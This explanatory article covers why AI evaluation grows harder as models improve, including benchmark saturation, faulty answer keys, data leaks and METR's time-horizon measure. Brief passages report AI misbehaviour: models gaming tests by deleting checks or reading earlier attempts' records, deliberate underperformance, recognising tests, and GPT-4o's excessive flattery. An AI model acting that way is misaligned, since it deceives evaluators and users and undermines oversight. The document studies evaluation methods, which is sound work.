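# How the difficulty of evaluating AI changes as models become more capable

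## What does an AI evaluation measure, and what makes one difficult?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Testers give the model a task, record what it does and score the result by some rule. Developers use the scores to compare models and find faults, and governments use them to judge danger. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that highly consequential decisions about releasing models rest partly on these tests. They also find that reliable safety testing before release has become harder.

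AI evaluation is much older than chatbots. John Pavlus's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes a US defence agency's 1987 speech-recognition test, in which the best AI systems did no better than "dumb" statistical methods. The result helped dry up funding for the field. In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet image-classification contest so clearly that researchers and money came flooding back.

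### One test, from task to claim

A team that wants to know how well a model fixes software bugs might collect 100 bug reports from real projects, each with the unfixed code. The model reads a report and edits the code. A program then checks that the tests that failed because of the bug now pass, and that the tests that passed before still do. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, works the same way, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

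A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like this one. The grader decides whether an answer is right. Here the grader is a program, but it could be an answer key, another model or a person. A good grader checks what happened and ignores the model's report of it. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent tells the customer the flight is booked, but success depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

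Models do not give the same output every time, so testers often run each task more than once. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, typically makes eight attempts at each of roughly 230 tasks and marks each attempt pass or fail (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The score also depends on how testers combine the attempts. A model that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The first figure is more relevant to a programmer who can throw away bad fixes, and the second to a company whose agent handles customers' refunds.

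Suppose the model fixes 62 of the 100 bugs, with one attempt at each. Whether that is a good result depends on how many other models and people can fix. The human baseline is the measured performance or working time of skilled people on the same tasks. A score of 62 is impressive if professional programmers with an afternoon per bug fix 65, but not if they fix 99. METR bases its whole scale on human working time. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff estimate how long an expert needs for each task before they score the models.

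Suppose a model fixes 62 of the 100 bugs in a test. Concluding that it "can fix most bugs in ordinary software" requires assuming that the 100 bugs resemble ordinary bugs, that the checks catch wrong fixes, and that the answers weren't in the model's training data. Even if all of that holds, the score depends partly on which bugs the team happened to collect. For a random sample of 100, the usual 95% margin of error puts the wider success rate anywhere from about 52% to 72%. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference and not a direct measurement, because anyone who reads ability into it already has some theory, usually unstated, of what being able to do the task means. Some inference of this kind is unavoidable, since few people care about those particular 100 bugs. Burnham (2026) makes the related point in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*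 that a good benchmark should be informative about more than one specific task.

Researchers often generalize too quickly from the models they test. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models in the study. Many of those models were well behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the audit does not show that the conclusions were false, because nobody reran the old tests on newer models.

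The bug test is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do when it tries. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when left to choose. The same 100 bugs could serve for both. To measure propensity, a tester would watch what the model does when it gets stuck, especially whether it reports the failure or secretly deletes the check it cannot pass. Pre-deployment testing (testing before a developer releases a model or uses it widely) normally includes both kinds of evaluation. Some of these tests look for dangerous abilities that would require the stronger safeguards the developer has promised.

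### Why a failure proves less than a success

If the model fails on bug number 37, it may lack the skill, or the report may have been ambiguous, the model may have had no way to run the code, it may have hit a time limit, or the checking program may have been broken. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that a failed performance does not necessarily mean that the competence is missing. A success is much easier to interpret, because it shows that the model can produce a working fix. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability. The model that fixed 62 bugs might fix only 62 under any conditions, or it might fix 90 with better instructions and a longer time limit, and the score alone doesn't show which.

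A model's score can be far below its actual ability. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at Anthropic then examined the failures and found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made the original result impossible to reproduce exactly. After the faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), it scored 95%. Because both changed together, it's unclear how much each contributed, but the first score greatly understated how well the model could do this work. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also warns that bugs in a test can make a pass rate understate what a model can do, and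 its staff now read the records of the attempts as well as counting passes. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is probably broken.

This asymmetry would remain even if tests were perfectly designed. Someone with normal colour vision can pretend to be colour-blind in an eye test, but a colour-blind person can't pretend to see the hidden number. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a formal version of this. If a model can distinguish everything its evaluator can, it can also answer as though it distinguished less. A model that distinguishes less than its evaluator must eventually make a mistake on some pair of inputs that look identical to it. Mahran concludes that behaviour alone cannot establish that a model lacks an ability unless the tester assumes the model is cooperating. The proofs concern an idealised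 evaluator and the distinctions a model can draw, which are necessary for a skill but don't guarantee it. They don't show how often real models hide what they can do.

The lower bound holds only if the model passes without cheating, and only for the kind of task in the test. In some internal tests, Anthropic found Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts, and such a pass is poor evidence of programming skill. A model that fixes 62 tidy, well-described bugs may also do worse on a company's tangled code. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and the real tasks they can do reliably.

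A lower bound on a model's capability is useful to someone buying a coding assistant. Safety testers often need an upper bound, because they want to show that a model *cannot* do something, such as help a novice make a weapon. The Singapore group says that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that the worst behaviour testers find is normally only a lower bound on the worst harm possible. In one of its examples, OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 reportedly missed how excessively the GPT-4o model flattered and agreed with people, which led it to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users.

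### Four conditions for an informative test

We can learn much from a score only if the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard, the grader is accurate, the model performs as well as it can, and the test conditions resemble real use. Each of these requirements becomes harder to meet as models become more capable.

The test can't rank frontier models if they all fix 98 or more of the 100 bugs, or if they all fix none. In the standard logistic model of test-taking, the information a pass-or-fail task gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of passing. That is 0.25 for a task that a model passes half the time and about 0.02 for one that it passes 98% of the time. As models improve, they pass more tasks nearly every time, and those tasks then give little information. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in one year, and its best scores bunch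 near the top, which means the benchmark is close to saturation. Benchmarks traditionally used short text-only questions that were easy to grade and that human experts answered better than models did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, declares that approach obsolete in *RIP classic benchmarks*.

Graders make mistakes when capable models find good answers that nobody anticipated. In one airline-booking task, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, and the grader marked it as a failure. Graders can also penalize models for following instructions. In several tasks, METR told models to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only those that exceeded it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. These errors can be fixed, but it is less clear how to grade work that has no answer key,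 such as the design of new AI evaluations, which a program probably could not judge. When METR had models design evaluations, its own staff had to score the designs, and they judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Testers used to get a model's best performance mostly by wording the question well. Now they also have to choose its tools, its scaffold, how long it may reason and how much computing power it may use, and any of these choices can lower the score. Papers often leave these settings out. Among those on models with an optional reasoning mode, Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether it was on. A sufficiently capable model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers have seen in experiments. Propensity evaluations, by contrast, aim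 to measure a model's ordinary behaviour, so urging it to try as hard as possible could distort the result.

An evaluation also needs to resemble real use. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models that researchers had tuned to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Realism is harder to achieve with more capable models, partly because people give them longer and messier jobs, which are difficult to recreate in a laboratory, and partly because some models can tell a test from real use.

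### Hard tasks, costly tests and doubtful conclusions

People who say AI is getting harder to evaluate may mean that the tasks have to be harder, that the tests cost more to run, or that the results are harder to interpret. It helps to distinguish these because a test can be difficult in one way and easy in the others.

Evaluating a model mainly takes time, computing power and expert labour. If a model works on a problem for days, testing it on that problem also takes days. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told a conference panel in 2026 that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it, according to The Information, a technology news site. This would be a serious problem even if every result were clear. Small differences also take more work to detect. Anthropic suggests that 20 to 50 simple tasks are a great start for a team building a new agent, because early changes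 have big effects, but a mature agent may need a larger and harder set.

Now consider a test of whether a model will own up to a mistake when it thinks nobody is checking. The task takes almost no skill and costs pennies to run. The conclusion, however, is very doubtful if the model may have guessed that it was a test. At the other extreme are problems that are ferociously hard to solve and comparatively easy to draw conclusions from. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast discussion among the group's staff, covers a benchmark made of real unsolved problems in mathematics. No model can have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem, so a correct solution is about as good as evidence of ability gets. (A failure, of course, puts the model in the same position as every mathematician who has tried.)

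This is why harder tasks don't necessarily make testing harder overall. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and there is plenty of evidence for that. But the Epoch discussion also covers how AI can speed up building new benchmarks, and where a program can check the result, testers can make tasks harder without making the grading less certain. Some questions also get easier to answer as models improve. For example, testers have to argue about whether a model that keeps failing to break into a test network could do it with better tools or more time, but they no longer have to once it gets in unaided by a route the test was meant to allow.

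## Why do benchmarks stop telling the best models apart?

On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the best of the leading 2025 models scored 99.2% and the fifth best scored 98.2%, a difference of five problems. Even a perfect model would beat the leader by only four problems, so the test has almost no room left to show that one model is better than another.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are also near the highest the test allows. If the scores are that close together but not near the maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated. One example of a stagnated benchmark is LiveBench, whose makers update it regularly to limit leaks. Its top five models were within 1.1 points of each other, but their scores were only about 79%.

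A stagnated benchmark can become useful again if its leading models share a weakness that a new kind of model lacks. In a slide summary of the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as a case where this can happen. But noisy scoring or faulty questions can also keep scores close together, and then a better model may not end the stagnation. Stagnation also lasts longer on some benchmarks than on others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared successive generations of openly available models on six benchmarks. On four of them, the best score achievable with a given amount of training compute hardly changed, while in mathematics it kept rising.

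### How close is too close?

Akhtar and colleagues express the bunching as a number between 0 and 1. They start with the luck involved in which questions a test happens to contain. For a score *s* on *n* questions, the usual standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). They replace *n* with a smaller "effective" number of questions, √*n*. If the first model scores *s*₁ and the fifth scores *s*₅, the standard error of the gap between them is

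SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

Dividing the gap by this error gives *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and the saturation index is exp(−*R*²). The index is 1 if the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and its first- and fifth-ranked models score 92% and 90%. The effective size is 100, so the standard error is √[(0.0736 + 0.09)/100], or about 4 percentage points. The two-point gap is about half the standard error (*R* ≈ 0.49), and the index is about 0.78, which is high saturation. If the calculation used all 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.4 points, *R* would be 4.9, and the index would be almost zero, meaning the two models would be easy to tell apart.

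This also happens with real benchmarks. The table lists five benchmarks from the study, with an added column that applies the same formula using the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index with √*n* | Index with *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
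| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

Neither column is right, in my reading of the numbers one would want from such an index:

 the first is too quick to call models equal, and the second is too slow. With √*n*, the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is only 1.2 standard errors, which would fail the usual 95% test of a real difference. With *n*, MATH-500 hardly counts as saturated, although the leader has four problems left to solve. The index also contains no term for the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a finished test from a stagnated one. That is why LiveBench tops the table at 79%.

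Akhtar and colleagues chose √*n* because benchmark sizes run from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using the full size would make the largest look unsaturated almost automatically. Switching to the full size barely changes the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of 60 (18.3%) stay in the same one of the study's five bands. The researchers say most of the moves are between neighbouring bands, though three of the five benchmarks in the table move two or three bands. The ranking is therefore fairly trustworthy, but any count of "saturated" benchmarks depends heavily on how size is counted, which the data can't determine.

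### What happened to 60 benchmarks

Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. To choose the benchmarks, the team reviewed 61 reports that developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba published between 2022 and 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that were regularly used and had clear scoring and usable leaderboards, then added others from the research literature to fill gaps. To see which properties were associated with saturation, 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format, authorship and other characteristics.

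Age predicted saturation only weakly. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against about 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Age was a more consistent predictor when the team considered all the benchmark properties together. They suspect that developers gradually tune their models to any fixed test, but acknowledge that they can't establish the cause from their data. A simpler explanation is that people wrote the older tests for weaker models. The figure for young benchmarks is more worrying for anyone about to build a new test, because it means that many tests saturate within two years.

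Larger benchmarks had lower saturation, but this is partly because of how the saturation index is calculated. The formula includes the number of questions, so a larger test always gets a lower value for the same scores.

The study found no sign that keeping test questions private prevents saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private tests saturated at the same rate as the whole group, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four did, so finding none saturated would have been only weak evidence that secrecy works. Akhtar and colleagues are right to warn against relying on secrecy alone, but their study provides little evidence about whether it helps.

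Expert-written tests seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard remained unsaturated after years of use. Expert authorship may be a real advantage, but its size is hard to judge because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. Multilingual tests also looked more durable, but they were on average 16 months younger than the English-only ones.

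### When the answer key is wrong

If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores about 95%. A model that scores higher must give some of the same wrong answers as the key. Near 95%, a small difference between two models may reflect only which of the key's errors each one happens to match.

Hard tests are especially prone to errors because few people can check them. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, some at research level, that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. If all of those errors had caused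 correct solutions to fail, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 58% on the old version. The true figure was probably higher, since some errors may not have changed the answer. Scores rose after the correction but the models stayed in broadly the same order, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* on the news aggregator backlist.

Test makers make the problem worse when they keep only the questions that current models appear to get wrong. A question with an incorrect answer key easily passes this filter, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong.

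Errors in a benchmark can also hide models' real weaknesses. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from 15 older benchmarks that most researchers had stopped using. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the apparent failures. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of faulty questions was larger than the share that frontier models were reported to get wrong.

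The models, which dated from January 2025 or earlier, had not mastered the material. On most of the cleaned-up benchmarks, none of them got everything right. Most of them failed a question about somebody who stirs coffee with a pen until "it" gets full of ink, which asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. Researchers had retired these tests because they assumed the last few errors were noise, so they had stopped looking for mistakes like this one. The method used to clean up the benchmarks also misses any bad answer that all the models agree with.

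### When the answers leak

Leaked test items raise scores because a model trained on the questions and answers can repeat answers it could not have worked out. Two equally capable models may then get different scores because one was trained on more of the test.

SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, had both problems. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working code. It also found that scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark's code repositories a model had seen in training. These faults can reinforce each other, because a model that remembers the original programmer's fix may pass a badly written check that rejects an equally good fix from another model.

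Leaks don't explain every high score. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that leaked problems had inflated frontier models' results on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Keeping a test private is hard because the tester usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the private questions. FrontierMath is mostly unpublished, but OpenAI helped pay for it and has exclusive access to part of it.

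### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows how quickly a test can go from nearly impossible to mostly solved. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it because few benchmarks were still hard for models. It has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. When *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

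Those two scores come from somewhat different tests, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and the 2025 models could not. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with tools such as web search. So tools probably account for only a small part of the rise. Web search can also expose a model to leaked answers, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It also had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had found it on such a site.

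Safeguards can distort the score too. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 9% of the questions and still scored 53%.

Nobody knows exactly how far a score of 74.2% is from the ceiling, because some of the questions are faulty. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. A wrong answer on this set is more likely to be the model's mistake than a wrong answer on the original exam. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. This lower score doesn't show that the refined set is harder, because the model and the test conditions were different.

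### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually replace it with a harder one, which makes new models difficult to compare with old ones. If one model scored 50% on an old test and another scores 50% on a new test, the scores alone don't show how far apart the models are. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by estimating model ability and benchmark difficulty together.

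Each model gets a capability *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI collects scores from many models and benchmarks and finds the values that fit them best. The units are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, and Epoch AI sets them by giving two reference models fixed values.

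Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 2, a hard one has difficulty 6, and both have a slope of 1. A model with capability 6 should score 98% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. A model with capability 7 should score 99% and 73%, so only the hard benchmark clearly separates the two. An older model with capability 2 would score 50% on the easy benchmark and 2% on the hard one. If enough models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, researchers can place all three models on the same scale even if no single benchmark suits them all.

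The ECI still needs at least one benchmark that the best models have not saturated. It also assumes that scores can rise to 100%, so a test with many errors in its answer key could make the strongest models look weaker than they are. And a single number can't show that one model is better at mathematics and another at writing code.

### Reading how models solved the easy tasks

Two models may solve the same problem in very different ways. One may go straight to the answer while the other tries several approaches until one happens to work. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups, tested whether such differences can predict how models will do on harder tasks.

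The researchers simulated saturation using old results. For each half-year, they took the three strongest models from the previous half-year and classed the tasks that all three had solved as "saturated". They used the remaining, harder tasks to measure each new model's true capability, with a statistical method similar to the one behind the ECI but applied to individual questions. Then they tried to predict that capability from the transcripts of saturated tasks that the new model had solved. A transcript is the full record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning and tool use.

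The best method for estimating a new model's capability was to have an AI judge compare two transcripts at a time. For 16 models across science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, its average squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the older ones. Its estimates were typically off by about 0.5 units on the capability scale, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or using features such as their length, did not do significantly better than the baseline overall.

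The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better on average than old ones. A forecast that continued the recent trend might have been harder to beat. Still, the results in coding are impressive, with an error of 0.14 against the baseline's 2.14. The method also beat the baseline on all six closed models tested in coding, even with the models' reasoning hidden. That matters because companies often don't release the reasoning of their best models, and hiding it had made predictions three to four times worse in coding, cybersecurity and science.

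The method was much less reliable in mathematics and science, where it did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. Its worst failure came in early 2025, with the first reasoning models in the sample, which work through a problem at length before answering. The judge underestimated the mathematical ability of all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Its average squared error on them was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts cut the error only to 3.37. The method was thus most wrong when a new kind of model made a sudden jump, which is when a safety tester would most want a warning.

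### Do benchmarks have less to tell us?

Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, thinks people are too pessimistic about saturation. On Epoch AI's podcast, he described the present as almost "a golden age of benchmarking". Early models could do so little that there wasn't much to measure. Current models can do far more, so people may learn a smaller share of what they want to know from benchmarks, but more in total. Even a benchmark that a model saturates on the day of its release is useful, in his view, because it shows that models can do something people had been unsure about.

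Burnham's best example is GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions from late 2023. He argues that models saturated it only in the winter of 2025, although reasoning models appeared in between and quickly saturated some mathematics benchmarks. GPQA was expensive to make because experts had to review each other's questions and check that people from other fields found them hard. His colleague Tom Adamczewski expects such costs to keep rising, but thinks the results will also be worth more.

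In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), Nathan Lambert writes that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. To address the shortage of good tests, Burnham suggests trying a few sample tasks on current models before spending months on a full benchmark. He says a task can be made into a benchmark if someone wants it done today and a model still can't do it after half a day of serious effort to help it.

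## Why are long tasks harder to use as a measure?

One way to keep a test difficult is to make its tasks longer. A model that can answer any exam question may still fail at a project that takes a programmer two days, where each fix exposes a new fault. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based on this idea. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Unlike an exam score, it has no maximum, because there is always a longer task. But someone has to build each longer task, and someone else has to be timed doing it.

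### From stopwatch to curve

METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR asks them to work as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead. The 29% comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley.

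The models attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. For each model, METR then fits the curve

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *p* is the model's chance of passing it, and the logarithms are natural ones. The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any other success rate:

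*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4, and 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 1.2 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon may therefore reach 80% only on tasks a tenth as long. These values are close to what METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long a person needs to do them, but people often think it means that the model can work alone for 12 hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, even around its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

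### Near the end of the task set

The 2025 version of METR's task set had 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised that to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still very few. If a model passes half of 31 tasks, the 95% margin of error on its success rate is about 18 percentage points either way, even if the tasks are all independent. Many of METR's tasks are not, because they come in families of similar tasks.

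None of the 228 tasks takes more than 30 hours. With the values in the example, a model would pass about 37% of 30-hour tasks, so the test has no tasks long enough that the model would nearly always fail. The formula extrapolates that part of the curve from results on shorter tasks.

A model's measured time horizon can fall even when its results improve. In a March 2026 note, METR altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

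A steep logistic curve puts the chance of passing a trivial task extremely close to 100%, so a single failure there fits very badly. A failure on a task with a 99.9% predicted success rate is penalized about as much as ten failures on tasks with a 50% rate. Models do occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the fitting procedure accommodates those failures by flattening the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR removed the failures, the curve steepened, the 50% horizon shrank, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours.

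The table compares the two situations. The slope of 0.95 is an approximation that reproduces METR's altered result.

| Human time for the task | Chance of passing with *h* = 12 hours, *β* = 0.6 | Chance of passing with *h* = 9 hours, *β* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 9 hours | 54% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 9% |

A good supply of tasks at the bottom of the table would show which curve is closer to the truth. METR had hardly any.

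Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of them can also change the result a lot. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, and without those 34 the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Five machine-learning research tasks among them account for almost all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these five, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 may just be unusually good at this kind of work, which involves optimising something against a score. In that case, its 12-hour horizon depends heavily on METR having included five such tasks.

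The human times are rough too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, because they will include some where a person was unusually slow or an estimate was too high. A rough correction for this brings Opus 4.6 down to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain, and that the data are consistent with no effect at all.

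METR's published intervals often stretch from half the estimate to double it, and they account for the choice of tasks but not for noise in the human times. Most of the reasonable alternatives in the note still fall inside these intervals. That is reassuring about the statistics, but the measurement is still imprecise, since an interval from 6 to 24 hours could cover very different models. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable with the existing tasks.

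### The price of a human baseline

The remedy is to add longer tasks, and the main obstacle is money. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people do each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. The science benchmark GPQA cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics at the time.

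Timings would be imprecise even with a budget of a million dollars. If errors in individual timings are independent and as large as METR estimates, the average of two people's timings would be within a factor of about two of the task's true length 80% of the time. Timing four people per task would narrow that to a factor of about 1.6 but double the cost.

Some human testers will also fail or give up on long tasks. METR has mostly played down its data on how often people succeed, because the testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with those imperfect human success rates anyway, because a fixed target of 50% or 80% doesn't change as tasks get longer. The objection is fair, since if half of the professionals fail a 30-hour task, a model that passes it 40% of the time is not far behind them. However, a tester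 who quits because the pay isn't worth another two days reveals little about what skilled people can do, and METR's data may not distinguish such testers well from those who couldn't do the task.

Evaluators can't avoid the cost of long tasks by joining short ones together. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. The parts of a genuinely long task depend on each other. For example, a programmer debugging a complex system can make sense of each new fault only by knowing what has already failed.

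*BRIDGE* (2026) offers a cheaper way to estimate how long the tasks in a new benchmark would take people, without timing anyone on them. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models pass it, then converts difficulty into human time using tasks whose human times are known. In its data, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The method finds that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, close to METR's original long-run estimate of six to seven months. For a 100-hour task, though, the conversion would rely on a pattern found among tasks that people have already done, and someone would still need to time people on a few very long tasks to check it.

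### Longer tasks and less tidy ones

METR released a harder set of tests in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour, and growing from that to 27 hours in 20 months means doubling about every 4.2 months. The estimated rate depends on which models and tasks are included, but both estimates are much faster than the original trend, in which horizons doubled every six to seven months.

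The new tasks address the shortage of long tasks in the old set. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR estimates that they would take people far longer than the old ones. If many of these times are expert estimates rather than measured times, they may be as rough as the estimates in the old set, which were often wrong by a factor of three or four. A 27-hour horizon is strong evidence that models can complete much longer tasks than they could in 2025, but weaker evidence that the horizon is 27 hours rather than 15 or 40.

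The update also compares models with people directly. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested. This comparison doesn't require a logistic curve or assumptions about tasks longer than 30 hours, and readers can understand it without knowing what a time horizon is. The result still depends on who the people were and how hard they tried.

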